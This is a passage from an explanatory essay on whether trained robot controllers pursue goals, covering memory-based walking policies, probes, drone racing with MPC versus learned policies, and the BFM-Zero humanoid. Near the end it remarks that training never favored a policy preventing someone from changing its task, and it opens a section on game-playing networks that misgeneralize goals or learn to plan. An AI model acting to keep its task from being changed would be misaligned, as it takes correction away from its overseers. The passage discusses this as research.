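A stimulus-response machine, as defined earlier, can have an internal state, which makes it much more flexible than a simple reflex. Training with domain randomization favors controllers that use this flexibility.

Suppose engineers train the thermostat for many houses whose heating and cooling units differ in strength. The next error is now $x + bu$, where $b$ is 0.5 in a house with a weak unit and 2 in a house with a strong one. With the original cost $x^2 + u^2$, the best gain is 0.781 for the weak unit and 0.414 for the strong one. A controller without memory has to compromise between these gains, but one with memory can start with a cautious push and observe the result. If a push of −2 degrees cools the room by only 1 degree, the unit is weak, and the controller can use a gain of 0.781 from then on without any change to its weights.

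OpenAI used recurrent memory in this way for a robot hand that it trained in randomized simulations in 2018 and 2019. In 2021, rapid motor adaptation did the same for four-legged robots with two separate networks. According to Pan and colleagues, one network condenses recent states and actions into a short list of numbers about the environment, and the other uses this list to choose movements.

Some robots learn while they operate. Interconnects' *Pretraining quadrupeds*, a history of the field, includes a 2022 project in which a four-legged robot learned to walk in the real world in 20 minutes. Such a system has to compute a reward while the robot moves, but it uses the reward only to update the weights.

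SWAQ's policy relies on a recurrent memory of 256 units. The robot has no camera, so it discovers a staircase by kicking the first step. Pan and colleagues used the decoder to track the memory's contents during such a collision in simulation. The true slope ahead was about 0.3 radians, but the decoded slope at the moment of contact was only 0.175. Less than half a second later, after further contacts, it had overshot to more than 0.5, and after about a second it was moving back toward the true value. In a recording of about nine seconds from a trial on real stairs, the humanoid hit the first step, lifted the blocked foot onto it and climbed to the top.

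So the same sensor readings can lead to different movements depending on what happened a moment earlier. Pan and colleagues compared controllers by the average terrain difficulty that simulated robots reached in training. SWAQ peaked at level 5.5 and a blind network without memory at 4.2. A third network, which received the last 16 observations at once, reached only 4.5, so access to past observations doesn't guarantee that a network uses them well. A policy with a terrain map reached 5.9.

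The robot can infer the terrain from its collisions and use the movements that worked on such terrain in training, so none of this requires it to evaluate outcomes.

### What a probe can find

Researchers look for information inside a network with a *probe*, a simple formula they fit to predict some variable from the network's internal activity. They judge the probe by its $R^2$ on new data. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

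Pan and colleagues froze the humanoid's policy and fitted probes to several of its layers. At the last layer before the output, the probes scored 0.76 for the body's velocity, 0.66 for the slope ahead and 0.54 for the heights of the surrounding terrain. The network receives neither the velocity nor the terrain as an input, so it must have inferred this information from the history of the robot's joints and body. The probes predicted the decoder's estimates of these quantities better, with scores of 0.88, 0.93 and 0.92, as expected, since the decoder computes its estimates from an earlier layer of the same network.

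The decoder's training signal explicitly favored activity from which one can recover velocity and terrain, so reward alone does not account for all of the information in that activity. When Pan and colleagues removed both parts of that signal and trained on reward alone, performance dropped more than when they removed either part alone. We can therefore infer little from the probe scores about what a network trained only on reward would retain.

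A variable that a probe can decode also need not affect behavior. For example, a layer might have one unit that carries the robot's tilt and another that carries the slope of the ground, with an output of 3 × tilt + 0 × slope. A probe could recover the slope perfectly, but deleting the slope unit wouldn't change the robot's movements. A probe can also rely on a correlation. If the robot always leans forward on slopes, a probe can estimate the slope from the tilt alone, even if no part of the network deals with slopes.

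In SWAQ, the information is still present after two layers that learned only to produce actions. The actions may depend on it, but even layers with random weights pass on much of what they receive. A better test is to alter the activity and watch what the robot does. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023) comes closer to this test by recording a controller's recurrent states before and after targeted disturbances.

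Pan and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to planning. They fed the decoder's prediction of the next observation back into the policy, which chose an action, and repeated this 50 times, so the two networks simulated a second of walking without any real sensor data. When the simulation started during steady climbing, the simulated robot kept climbing. When it started right after the first collision with a step, the robot ended up in an unstable pose, although the real rollout did not have to end that way.

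A planner could use predictions like these to compare several actions and pick the best. The robot has no decoder, and nothing outside the policy compares actions this way. The policy might make a small comparison internally, since a single pass through the network involves about 480,000 multiplications, but none of these measurements suggests that it does.

### Phases of a stride

Walking is repetitive, and several researchers have looked for this repetition in trained policies. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) studied HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that can move only forward, backward, up and down. They recorded 5,000 states of its body, grouped similar ones, and chose the number of groups that made the next group easiest to predict from the current one.

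This gave ten groups, which they interpreted as phases of the stride. The runner lands on its front leg, pulls the rear leg in, leans back and takes off again. Of the 546 states in the take-off phase, 276 led straight back to the start of the cycle and 244 led into four extra phases with another landing. The speed at which the body was pitching had more influence on the motor commands before the longer route than before the shorter one.

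Yasui and colleagues conclude that the policy has internally acquired a branching phase structure. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they grouped states of the body rather than activity in the network. The network also has no memory, so its only information about where the robot is in a stride comes from the body's current position and motion. A ball bouncing down a staircase also goes through repeating phases, without any controller. The branching after take-off may be due as much to the mechanics of a body pitching too fast as to any decision in the policy.

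Other studies examine the network itself. Jia and colleagues took a policy that outputs joint targets directly and analyzed its activity at three walking speeds. Two rhythms accounted for 78% to 89% of the activity that their method captured, one near the frequency of the foot movements and one at twice that frequency. However, the policy received a clock signal as input, so some rhythm was likely. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) had earlier searched HalfCheetah policies for single neurons that become active in particular phases.

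In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) estimated how many independent kinds of change in the input affect a policy's output. This number differed between phases of the stride, which an average over the whole stride hid. The differences were associated with how smoothly the robot moved, both in simulation and on hardware.

Rhythmic activity in the network is compatible with the robot being either a goal-directed agent or a stimulus-response machine. Probing the network for reward or value would be more likely to produce evidence that the robot pursues a goal. Pan and colleagues did not probe for either, and it is hard to find published work that does so for a walking policy.

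Decoding value from the policy network with a probe would not settle whether the network represents value. A robot that is tipping over has a low expected return, so a probe could estimate value from tilt and turning rate, which the network needs for balance anyway. SWAQ's critic is a separate network, and the training signal does not reward the policy for predicting value. A more convincing experiment would find the activity that tracks value, alter it so that one course of action looks worse, and check whether the robot switches to another.

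### Robots without central representations

Robots in the 1980s typically built an internal model of their surroundings, planned a route through it and only then moved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots could do without much of what AI researchers then thought necessary for intelligent behavior. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he proposed building robots from independent parts that run in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action. One part might make the robot wander while another steers it away from obstacles, and no central program chooses between goals.

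Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans from offices. It kept no information for longer than three seconds, and the parts that produced its behavior didn't exchange messages. When the wheels stopped in front of a can, the arm's controller detected that they were still and started moving the arm. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a light beam between its fingers. To find its way back, Herbert used different rules at doorways depending on whether it was holding a can, which it detected from the distance between its fingers. It didn't make maps or plan routes, though people who watched it tended to assume that it did.

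Walking robots support part of Brooks's case. SWAQ climbs stairs without an explicit goal, a planner or a map to consult, though an observer could easily think it had all three. HalfCheetah's stride also fits the idea that structure an observer might attribute to the controller can come from the body and the ground.

They don't show that representation is unnecessary. SWAQ's memory contains usable information about the terrain, and the version that engineers trained to retain such information performed better. This is compatible with Brooks's considered view. *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020) recounts his later explanation that robots could have partial models of the world, and that he had objected to complete, central models and explicit representations of goals.

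Engineers also depart from Brooks's method when they build these robots. Brooks tested robots in ordinary offices from the start, because a simplified environment can hide the real difficulties. SWAQ learned in a simulator, which is a detailed, explicit model of the world, and from a reward function that explicitly defines good walking. Engineers use both before the robot takes its first real step, just as they used the cost and the equation for the room to design the thermostat before it ran. A robot that runs without a world model or an explicit goal may therefore have needed both to learn its skills.

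It is unclear how far the lesson extends beyond walking. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do. The controllers of Seo and of Pan don't test that limit, because an operator or another program decides where the robot should go, including whether it should take the stairs, and sends the controller a velocity.

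## Racing drones: a trained policy against a controller that optimizes in flight

The walking controllers have no component designed to compare actions against an objective while the robot moves. In drone racing, researchers have flown the same track with a controller that makes this comparison and with a trained policy. The drone must pass through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible.

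### How model predictive control chooses an action

Throughout the flight, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the drone's physics to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, and a cost function to score each prediction. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, discards the rest, measures the drone's new state and starts again.

In a simplified example, a drone is 3 meters short of a hover point and approaching it at 2 meters per second. Each second, the controller can raise the speed by 1 meter per second, lower it by the same amount or leave it alone, and the drone then moves at the new speed for one second. Each sequence of three choices is scored by adding the squared distances from the point after one, two and three seconds, and lower scores are better. The table shows three of the 27 possible sequences.

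| Changes in speed | Meters short after 1, 2 and 3 seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, −1 | 0, −2, −3 | 13 |
| 0, −1, −1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| −1, −1, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 12 |

Speeding up gives the best result after one second but leaves the drone unable to brake in time. The sequence with a penalty of 1 is the best of all 27, so the controller holds the speed for now. Suppose the model predicted that the drone would next be 1 meter short of the hover point at a speed of 2, but a headwind leaves it 2 meters short at a speed of 1. The next step of the old plan would stop the drone there, but a new search finds a better sequence (hold, hold, brake) that ends at the hover point.

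A real drone's commands vary continuously, so the controller can't list every possible sequence of them. Usually a solver takes the previous plan as its first guess and improves it. With either method, the controller evaluates the objective at run time, whereas the linear regulator keeps only a fixed gain.

That objective is a substitute for lap time. Planning the fastest possible flight through all the gates takes hours of computation, so engineers give MPC an objective it can minimize within milliseconds. Song and colleagues tested two such substitutes. *Trajectory tracking* computes the fastest flight in advance, as a timetable of positions and speeds, and MPC then minimizes the squared deviation from that timetable. *Contouring control* follows a simpler path without a timetable and trades progress along the path against distance from it. *MPCC++* (2024) uses the same trade-off and adds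 safety constraints.

### Three controllers on one track

The third controller in the comparison was a trained policy with two layers of 256 units. It receives 36 numbers, which describe the drone's velocity, its orientation and the corners of the next two gates, and it outputs a total thrust and three turning rates. The main part of its training reward was

$$r = d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}} - 0.01\,|\omega|$$

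where $d$ is the distance to the center of the next gate, before and after the time step, and $\omega$ is the turning rate. A collision cost 10 points and finishing earned 10.

This reward, too, is a substitute for lap time, because a score given only once per lap offers a learner little guidance. The intermediate distances cancel when the rewards are summed, so a 20-meter gap between gates yields about 20 points whether the drone takes one second or two. A faster drone scores higher only because it reaches the later gates sooner, and discounting makes earlier points count for more.

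Song and colleagues designed all three controllers with a simple "nominal" model of the drone. In simulation, they tested each controller from 50 random starting positions, first on the nominal drone with some variation in thrust and drag, then on one with realistic aerodynamics. They also flew a physical drone. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful flights in these 2023 tests.

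| Drone | Trajectory tracking (MPC) | Contouring control (MPC) | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest when it worked. But the fastest possible plan uses all the available thrust throughout, leaving none to correct errors, and the physical drone crashed immediately after launch. Both MPC methods can fly a real drone at slower lap times. Earlier work achieved 6.12 seconds with a 100% success rate by planning with less thrust, and 5.8 seconds with contouring control after an expert tuned it at the track.

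Comparisons like this can make the learned controller look better than it is. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) finds that in tests of drones that follow trajectories, the two controllers often optimize different objectives, use different data about the task, and receive different information about upcoming waypoints. Song's team examined the difference in objectives directly.

### Why the trained policy won

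The researchers first trained a policy on exactly the cost that the tracking controller, MPC, minimizes. MPC deviated less from the timetable on average than this policy did, on both the nominal and the realistic drone, so better optimization does not explain why the trained policy won. Both controllers flew the nominal drone around the track in about 4.9 seconds, and both did much worse on the realistic one.

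The team then used the same learning algorithm to train one policy to track the timetable and another on gate progress, without randomizing the physics in training. Both policies flew well on the nominal drone. On the realistic drone, the tracking policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate.

Tracking a timed trajectory becomes a problem once the drone falls behind schedule. At 20 meters per second, a delay of 40 milliseconds puts the drone 0.8 meters from where it should be. The tracking objective then favors catching up, even if this means cutting a corner and hitting a gate. The gate-progress reward has no schedule, so a late drone can take a safe line from wherever it is. Accordingly, the critic's value estimates were high along safe approaches to the gate and low near its edges, while under the tracking objective the value was highest at the scheduled position.

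So designing a controller to evaluate an objective at run time is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing a task well. The tracking controller evaluates an explicit objective at every step and minimizes it better than a trained network does, but it crashes. The policy races well, although no part of it was designed to score outcomes. It might still do some scoring internally, as some game-playing networks learn to plan, but these results can be explained without assuming that it does.

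The goal that best predicts the tracking controller's behavior is the one it optimizes in flight, keeping to its timetable. An observer who knew about the timetable might expect the drone to cut a corner and hit a gate, but one who assumed the controller was trying to get around the track would not. For the trained policy, "get through the gates quickly" predicts behavior well, even on a drone with unfamiliar aerodynamics.

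Raising the tracking controller's thrust penalty during a flight would change its next command, whereas changing the policy's penalty on turning would affect its commands only after more training, as with the walking robot's torque penalty.

### Races against human champions

In June 2022, the gate-progress policy beat the lap times of three champion pilots who had practiced on the track for a week. But it had almost perfect measurements of its position from 36 motion-capture cameras, and it reacted with less delay than the pilots.

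A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed the external cameras, leaving each autonomous drone with one onboard camera and a set of motion sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone, from Delft University of Technology. Its policy has three layers of only 64 units and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, flying two laps in 17.18 seconds in the quarterfinal and 16.59 in the semifinal. The official results give no time for its human opponents in those heats, or for either drone in the final, so these were not close finishes. Two human pilots racing each other for the runner-up place took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds.

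MonoRace reached about 100 kilometers per hour on this track. Another team's system, which had separate planning and control modules, reached 43.2 kilometers per hour in the time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). The two systems differed in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of a trained policy.

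MonoRace shows how engineers change a frozen policy's priorities. The team trained several networks with different reward weights and other settings, and chose among them. The most reliable, M23, succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights. M17 was faster but crashed in two of its seven flights. After a crash or a repair, the team first flew one of the safer networks.

M16, the network that flew the semifinal and the final, began as a copy of M17, which the team had trained with a reward for progress. The team then retrained the copy with the weight on progress set to zero, so no single reward formula describes all of the winning drone's training.

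The reward also included a penalty for not looking at the gates, because the drone needs to see them to work out its position. The policy receives the position estimate with no measure of uncertainty, so it has no input indicating when it needs more information, though a spectator who notices the camera staying on a gate might conclude that the drone is seeking it.

MonoRace uses a model of the drone's physics in flight. When sharp turns push the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, the system substitutes the model's predicted acceleration. M17 completed two of four flights without this correction and all three flights with it. The system uses the model only to estimate the drone's state, not to compare actions, so a controller can have a world model at run time without being a run-time optimizer.

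A human pilot, Minchan Kim, won the next championship in January 2026. Kim beat the drone of TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, by five heats to four (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). TII's drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds (Bernama, *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*), but in the deciding heat it clipped a gate and couldn't recover. A researcher on the team told Dajani that human pilots can recover from such mistakes, and that unfamiliar lighting or another drone nearby can disrupt the autonomous drone's sensors.

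Neither news report explains how TII's drone chose its actions, so the loss is not evidence against trained policies in particular. MonoRace had a related weakness in 2025, when it came third in a race between four autonomous drones after flying into another drone it had no means of detecting. Replanning would not have prevented the collision unless the controller also had information about the other drone.

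### An optimizer inside a trained policy

Some researchers combine the two approaches. In an earlier project that Song and Scaramuzza describe, a drone flew through fast-moving gates. A learned policy set a few high-level variables that are hard to optimize in flight, and MPC computed the commands.

*Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) makes MPC the last layer of the policy. At each step, a network turns the observation into the coefficients of a quadratic cost function. A solver then uses a model of the drone's physics to find the actions that minimize this cost over the next few steps, and the drone carries out the first one. Training again rewards progress through the gates. Because the solver is differentiable, the training algorithm can calculate how small changes in the coefficients would change the solver's answer, and it uses this to adjust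 the network.

The hybrid raced as well as an ordinary trained policy on a physical drone. Its lap time was 5.40 seconds, against 5.39 for the ordinary policy, and its success rate was 87.5%, against 85.7%. The two differed more in simulations of conditions that training had not covered.

| Share of successful flights | Trained policy | Tracking MPC | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal track, wider range of starts | 74.8% | 64.9% | 90.4% |
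| Vertical track, wider range of starts | 53.6% | 72.3% | 64.5% |
| Vertical track, strong wind | 6.5% | 0% | 83.3% |

The wind's force was 1.5 times the drone's weight, and neither learned controller had trained in wind. Tracking MPC did best on the vertical track without wind, but it flew less than half as fast as the other two controllers.

The hybrid needs much more computation. Training took eleven and a half hours instead of 21 minutes, and each decision took 13.5 milliseconds instead of 0.5, even though the solver looked only two steps ahead. Looking five steps ahead took 37.5 milliseconds, well over the 20 available. In *CA-AC-MPC*, Buo, Cammarota and colleagues (2026) have since cut both training and decision times by running the solver on a graphics processor, without reducing control performance in simulated races.

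The hybrid optimizes at run time, but it minimizes a cost over two steps rather than maximizing the training reward. The network produces new coefficients for that cost with every observation. In the extreme case, the network could choose an action $u^*$ by itself and output the cost $(u - u^*)^2$, and the solver would return $u^*$. Like the similar cost for the frozen thermostat, this would only restate a stimulus-response rule. The wind test suggests that this hybrid's optimization does more than that, because adding the solver and its physics model greatly changed how the drone coped with something new.

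Romero and colleagues also checked whether the learned cost reflects rewards beyond the two steps. They trained a hybrid to hover and took the slope and curvature of the critic's value estimate at about half a million points. A linear formula predicted the cost's coefficients from these quantities with high accuracy, but it failed when they repeated the test on random data. The cost that the drone minimizes in flight contains much of the same information about long-term reward as the critic, which isn't needed in flight. Hovering is an easy case, since its reward was itself quadratic. Engineers also built the optimizer into the policy, and training supplied only its objective.

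## A humanoid that can be handed a new reward while in use

Engineers had to retrain a racing drone's network to change its priorities. BFM-Zero, a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid, instead takes the task as an input. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained it in simulation without choosing a specific task. After training, a person can write a reward function, such as one that gives points for holding the wrists more than a meter high, and convert it into $z$, a list of 256 numbers. The robot raises its arms when given this list, and other lists make it walk backward or sit down without any change to its weights.

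An ordinary walking robot also takes commands, but a command only sets the target velocity in a reward formula that engineers chose before training. With BFM-Zero, a person can write the formula after training.

### Separating visits from rewards

A critic estimates future reward, so its estimates go out of date when the reward changes. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced *forward-backward representations* to avoid this problem, and BFM-Zero uses them. The method predicts which states the robot will visit and applies the reward afterward.

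Let $M(s')$ be the expected number of visits to state $s'$ after the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The expected return is then each state's reward times its expected visits, added up over all states:

$$\sum_{s'} r(s')\,M(s')$$

A humanoid has far too many states for a table of visits, so two networks approximate it. The backward network, $B(s')$, summarizes a state as a short list of numbers. The forward network, $F(s,a,z)$, produces a list of the same length that summarizes where the robot will go if it takes action $a$ now and then carries on with task $z$. Training adjusts both networks so that

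$$M(s') \approx \rho(s')\;F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')$$

where $\rho(s')$ is how common the state is in the stored training data, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Putting this into the sum of rewards gives

$$\sum_{s'} r(s')\,M(s') \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\,r(s')\,B(s')$$

The last sum contains everything that depends on the reward, and it is what the method uses as $z$. In practice, a program estimates it by averaging over $N$ stored states:

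$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

So $F \cdot z$ estimates the future reward for the task that $z$ encodes.

Suppose a robot has three equally common states: arms raised, with $B = (1,0)$; crouching, with $B = (0,1)$; and standing, with $B = (1,1)$. A reward of 1 for raised arms, 0 for crouching and 1 for standing gives

$$z = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[(1,0) + (0,0) + (1,1)\right] = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

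Rewarding only crouching gives $z = (0, \tfrac{1}{3})$. Suppose the robot can choose between two routines, "reach" and "squat". With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted visits add up to 10.

| Routine | $F$ | Visits (raised, crouching, standing) | $F \cdot z$ for rewards 1, 0, 1 | $F \cdot z$ for rewards 0, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | (12, 3) | 4, 1, 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Squat | (3, 12) | 1, 4, 5 | 6 | 4 |

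The first reward favors reaching and the second favors squatting, although $F$ and $B$ are the same. In this example $F$ doesn't depend on $z$, because each choice commits the robot to a whole routine. A real robot keeps choosing, and its later choices depend on the task, so $F$ needs $z$ as an input.

Learning $F$ and $B$ requires no reward. Training adjusts the networks so that, on recorded movements, the visits expected now match the visit to the next state plus the discounted visits expected from there. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the match is perfect, always taking the action with the highest $F \cdot z$ is optimal for whatever reward produced $z$. The values are then correct for this policy, and a policy that already takes the best action by its own correct values can't be improved.

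### What a short list loses

A perfect fit is not possible for a real robot. In the example, rewards of 1, 1 and −1 give $z = (0,0)$, so every action gets an estimate of 0. This is correct for both routines, since 4 + 1 − 5 = 0. But a third routine, in which the robot only stands, would have a return of −10 and still get an estimate of 0, because two numbers per state are too few to describe all three routines.

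Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action, which for continuous movement means infinitely many. With fewer, the value estimates for some rewards can be wrong by any amount. The rewards people write may not be among the worst cases, so the loss has to be measured.

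Li and colleagues varied the length of $z$. The average score on reward tasks rose from 214 with 32 numbers to 307 with 512, then fell to 252 with 1,024. On some of the tasks where the largest model did badly, searching directly for a better $z$ let it match or beat smaller models. Its policy could already perform those tasks, but the averaging formula had produced a poor $z$ for them.

### What runs on the robot

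When only a few actions are possible, a controller can compute $F \cdot z$ for each one at every step and choose the action with the highest value. Touati and Ollivier's original controller does this, so it is a run-time optimizer, even though it compares stored predictions and never simulates the future.

A humanoid's joint commands vary continuously, so Li and colleagues trained a separate policy network to produce a high-scoring action directly. It receives $z$ and a short history of sensor readings and commands, and it sets targets for 29 joints 50 times a second. The policy has 31.9 million of the system's 440.5 million weights. $F$ requires exact information about the simulated body that the real robot can't measure, so the robot can't use $F$ to compare actions. $B$ needs such information too, but the program that computes $z$ can apply $B$ to states saved from the simulator, and Li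 and colleagues used 400,000 of these.

Training taught the policy to maximize more than $F \cdot z$. The full quantity is

$$F\cdot z + \lambda_D\,Q_D + \lambda_R\,Q_R$$

where $Q_D$ and $Q_R$ come from two ordinary critics and the $\lambda$s are fixed weights. $Q_D$ is higher for movements that resemble 40 recordings of human motion, each several minutes long. $Q_R$ covers penalties for slipping feet, jerky commands, joints near their limits and similar hazards. Removing the penalties made little difference in simulation but left the real robot highly unstable.

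A new reward changes only $z$, so it can't switch off the other two terms. Someone who wants the robot to slide across a polished floor can write a reward for sliding, but no number of new rewards would remove the tendency to avoid foot slip that training built into the weights.

### How well it follows a new reward

Li and colleagues tested 24 rewards for standing, walking, turning, crouching or sitting, raising the arms, and combinations of these. Each run lasted 500 steps, with at most 1 point per step. They also tested whether the robot could reach a given pose and follow a recorded motion. Errors in the table are distances from the target in radians, measured over all 29 joints together, so an error of 1.1 is about 12 degrees per joint.

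| Version | Average return on reward tasks | Pose error | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, fixed physics | 299.3 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Deployable, randomized physics | 221.9 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Deployable, second simulator | 207.3 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

The privileged version had exact simulator information throughout, so it could not run on a real robot. The deployable version scored 26% lower on rewards but only 2% worse on tracking. The physics also varied for one version but not the other, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from poorer information.

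Li and colleagues suggest that many of the rewards give little credit for a near miss. Computing $z$ is also unreliable because each calculation uses a random sample of stored states. With the reward for standing still, a few samples led to very poor behavior. States from human recordings gave better results for ordinary walking, while states from the robot's own training gave better results for turning on the spot and crouching.

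On the physical G1, the researchers tried rewards for velocity, wrist height and pelvis height. The robot walked in the requested directions, sat, crouched and raised its arms. It also walked backward with its arms up when the researchers summed the rewards for those two behaviors. They describe these results without giving scores, so the evidence that new rewards work on hardware is qualitative. They did measure tracking on six motions, and the average error was 1.14 on the real robot and 0.80 in the randomized simulator.

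### Before and after BFM-Zero

Because 500 points may be unattainable on many tasks, a controller trained separately for each task is a better standard of comparison. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Meta Motivo, a simulated predecessor of BFM-Zero. Across 45 rewards, Meta Motivo averaged 61% of the score of the best controller for each task, which was usually trained from scratch for that task. A planner with access to the true simulator scored about 18% more than Meta Motivo but took at least 30 minutes for a 300-step run, compared with about 12 seconds for Meta Motivo, including the time to compute $z$.

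Fifty people also compared videos of Meta Motivo with videos of the separately trained controllers. They judged the two about equally successful at the reward tasks, despite the gap in scores, and found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases. The written rewards often did not specify a style of movement, which came instead from the training on human recordings. An observer who knew only the reward would therefore predict Meta Motivo's behavior less well than one who also knew about the recordings.

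BFM-Zero can accept only rewards about its own body. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood et al., 2026) points out that $B$ receives no information about objects, so $z$ cannot encode a reward for opening a door. BFM-Zero can be asked to walk forward but not to walk to the kitchen, because its learned goals leave out its position in the world and the direction it faces (*BeJEPA*, 2026).

*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a humanoid handling a box by having $B$ also summarize the box and the robot's hand contacts. The formula for $z$ stayed essentially the same. In simulation, the robot carried the box to its target in 94.3% of runs, pushed it there in 75.0% and kicked it there in 70.0%. When a strong force knocked it over halfway through carrying, the robot still succeeded in 89.3% of runs, compared with 1.3% for a method that plans reference motions. A real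 G1 also retried after failing to lift the box.

However, carrying the box required several rewards. Han and colleagues wrote one for each phase, such as lifting, transporting and lowering, and the system switched from one $z$ to the next according to the box's distance, contact and progress. People set the order of the phases, not the policy.

### A second kind of devaluation test

Neuroscientists call a stored prediction of future visits a *successor representation*, and it complicates the devaluation test. Suppose a rat stores the prediction that pressing a lever leads to eating a pellet, but not the steps in between. Once a pellet has made the rat ill, multiplying the predicted visits by their new value immediately gives pressing a low score, so the rat passes the test without searching through consequences. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free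 mechanisms* makes the general point that choices that look model-based can come from simpler learning over such predictions.

Changing the order of events can reveal the stored prediction. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which people first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. Later they see only the ends of the sequences, with either the two rewards or the two final pictures swapped, and then choose between the two starting pictures. A stored prediction of which pictures will follow still gives the right answer if the rewards were swapped. If the pictures were swapped, that prediction is out of date, and only someone who works through the new sequence will choose correctly. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* accordingly describes behavior based on a successor representation as "not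 fully goal-directed".

BFM-Zero responds to a new reward as soon as someone recomputes $z$, even if the reward was written after training. The walking robot could not do this when its torque penalty changed. But the result is little evidence about whether BFM-Zero's policy evaluates outcomes, because the formula for $z$ combines the new reward with the stored states before the policy receives anything. The rat, by contrast, had to work out for itself what the bad pellet meant for pressing.

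Changes to the robot's physics are harder. Li and colleagues fixed a 4-kilogram weight to the G1's torso and gave it the usual $z$ for standing on one leg. It lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. Training had varied the mass of each body part by only 5%, so the policy could adapt to small differences but not to this one. Li and colleagues then searched in simulation for a better $z$, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds with no change to the network's weights.

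### A goal or an instruction

$z$ arguably gives the robot a goal. A $z$ computed from a reward specifies which results are good and leaves the movement open, unlike a command such as "bend the left knee by 30 degrees". The robot can also persist. While it held a pose with its arms out, the researchers kicked it, pushed it and dragged it to the ground. Although $z$ stayed the same throughout, the robot took recovery steps or stood up, then returned to the pose. The assumption that it is trying to hold the pose predicts all of this well.

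But about 30% of training runs started with the robot in a fallen position, so the policy was trained extensively on getting up under many values of $z$. A learned mapping from body state and $z$ to joint targets would produce the same recovery without evaluating any outcomes. The pose is a good predictive goal whether or not the policy evaluates outcomes.

The policy also receives no sign that $z$ came from a reward. To request a pose, a person sets $z = B(s)$ for that pose, and to request a motion, a program supplies a sequence of such lists. *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a sentence, turns it into an imagined sequence of observations, and has a pretrained agent imitate that sequence. *OMG* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) controls a real G1 with language or music and uses no reward at run time. It generates a reference motion, which a second network follows.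 *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) describes the aim of this research as "controllable" agents that can follow arbitrary instructions, and "instruction" seems the better word for $z$ too, as long as an instruction can specify a result instead of a movement.

$F$ predicts future visits assuming $z$ stays the same, so training never favored actions that would preserve the policy's task by stopping someone from changing $z$. Once a new $z$ arrives, the old one affects behavior only through the robot's current position and its brief history of readings and commands.

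Swaminathan and colleagues separate the objective from the policy even more clearly in their use of BFM-Zero. They wanted a simulated G1 to carry a cube to a door, press the handle with the cube and push the door open, a task that no single $z$ from the formula can express. They scored physical results directly, such as how far the handle had moved. Their program proposes small changes to the joint targets, calculates which changes to $z$ would produce them, and simulates 1,024 candidates for 0.8 seconds each. It applies the best one for 0.4 seconds, then searches again. The robot completed the task in all ten runs with the same frozen weights.

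This is model predictive control, except that the search chooses $z$ instead of motor commands, and BFM-Zero keeps the robot balanced and coordinated. The search is too slow for a real robot and needs a simulator it can reset. Within the simulator, the combined system is a run-time optimizer, and a person can give it a new objective by changing the scores in the search program.

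## Game-playing networks that follow the wrong goal or learn to plan

People wrote the optimizing part of every run-time optimizer described so far, whether it was a drone's model predictive control or the program that searched for new instructions for BFM-Zero. Training could also produce an optimizer that nobody wrote. Researchers have looked for one in networks that play simple video games, where they can move the goal, alter the network's internal activity and see exactly what changes.

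Of three well-studied networks, one learned to play CoinRun, one to find cheese in mazes, and one to solve the puzzle game Sokoban. Although all three were trained by model-free reinforcement learning, with a policy and a critic but no built-in planner, researchers found very different things inside them.

### Moving the coin

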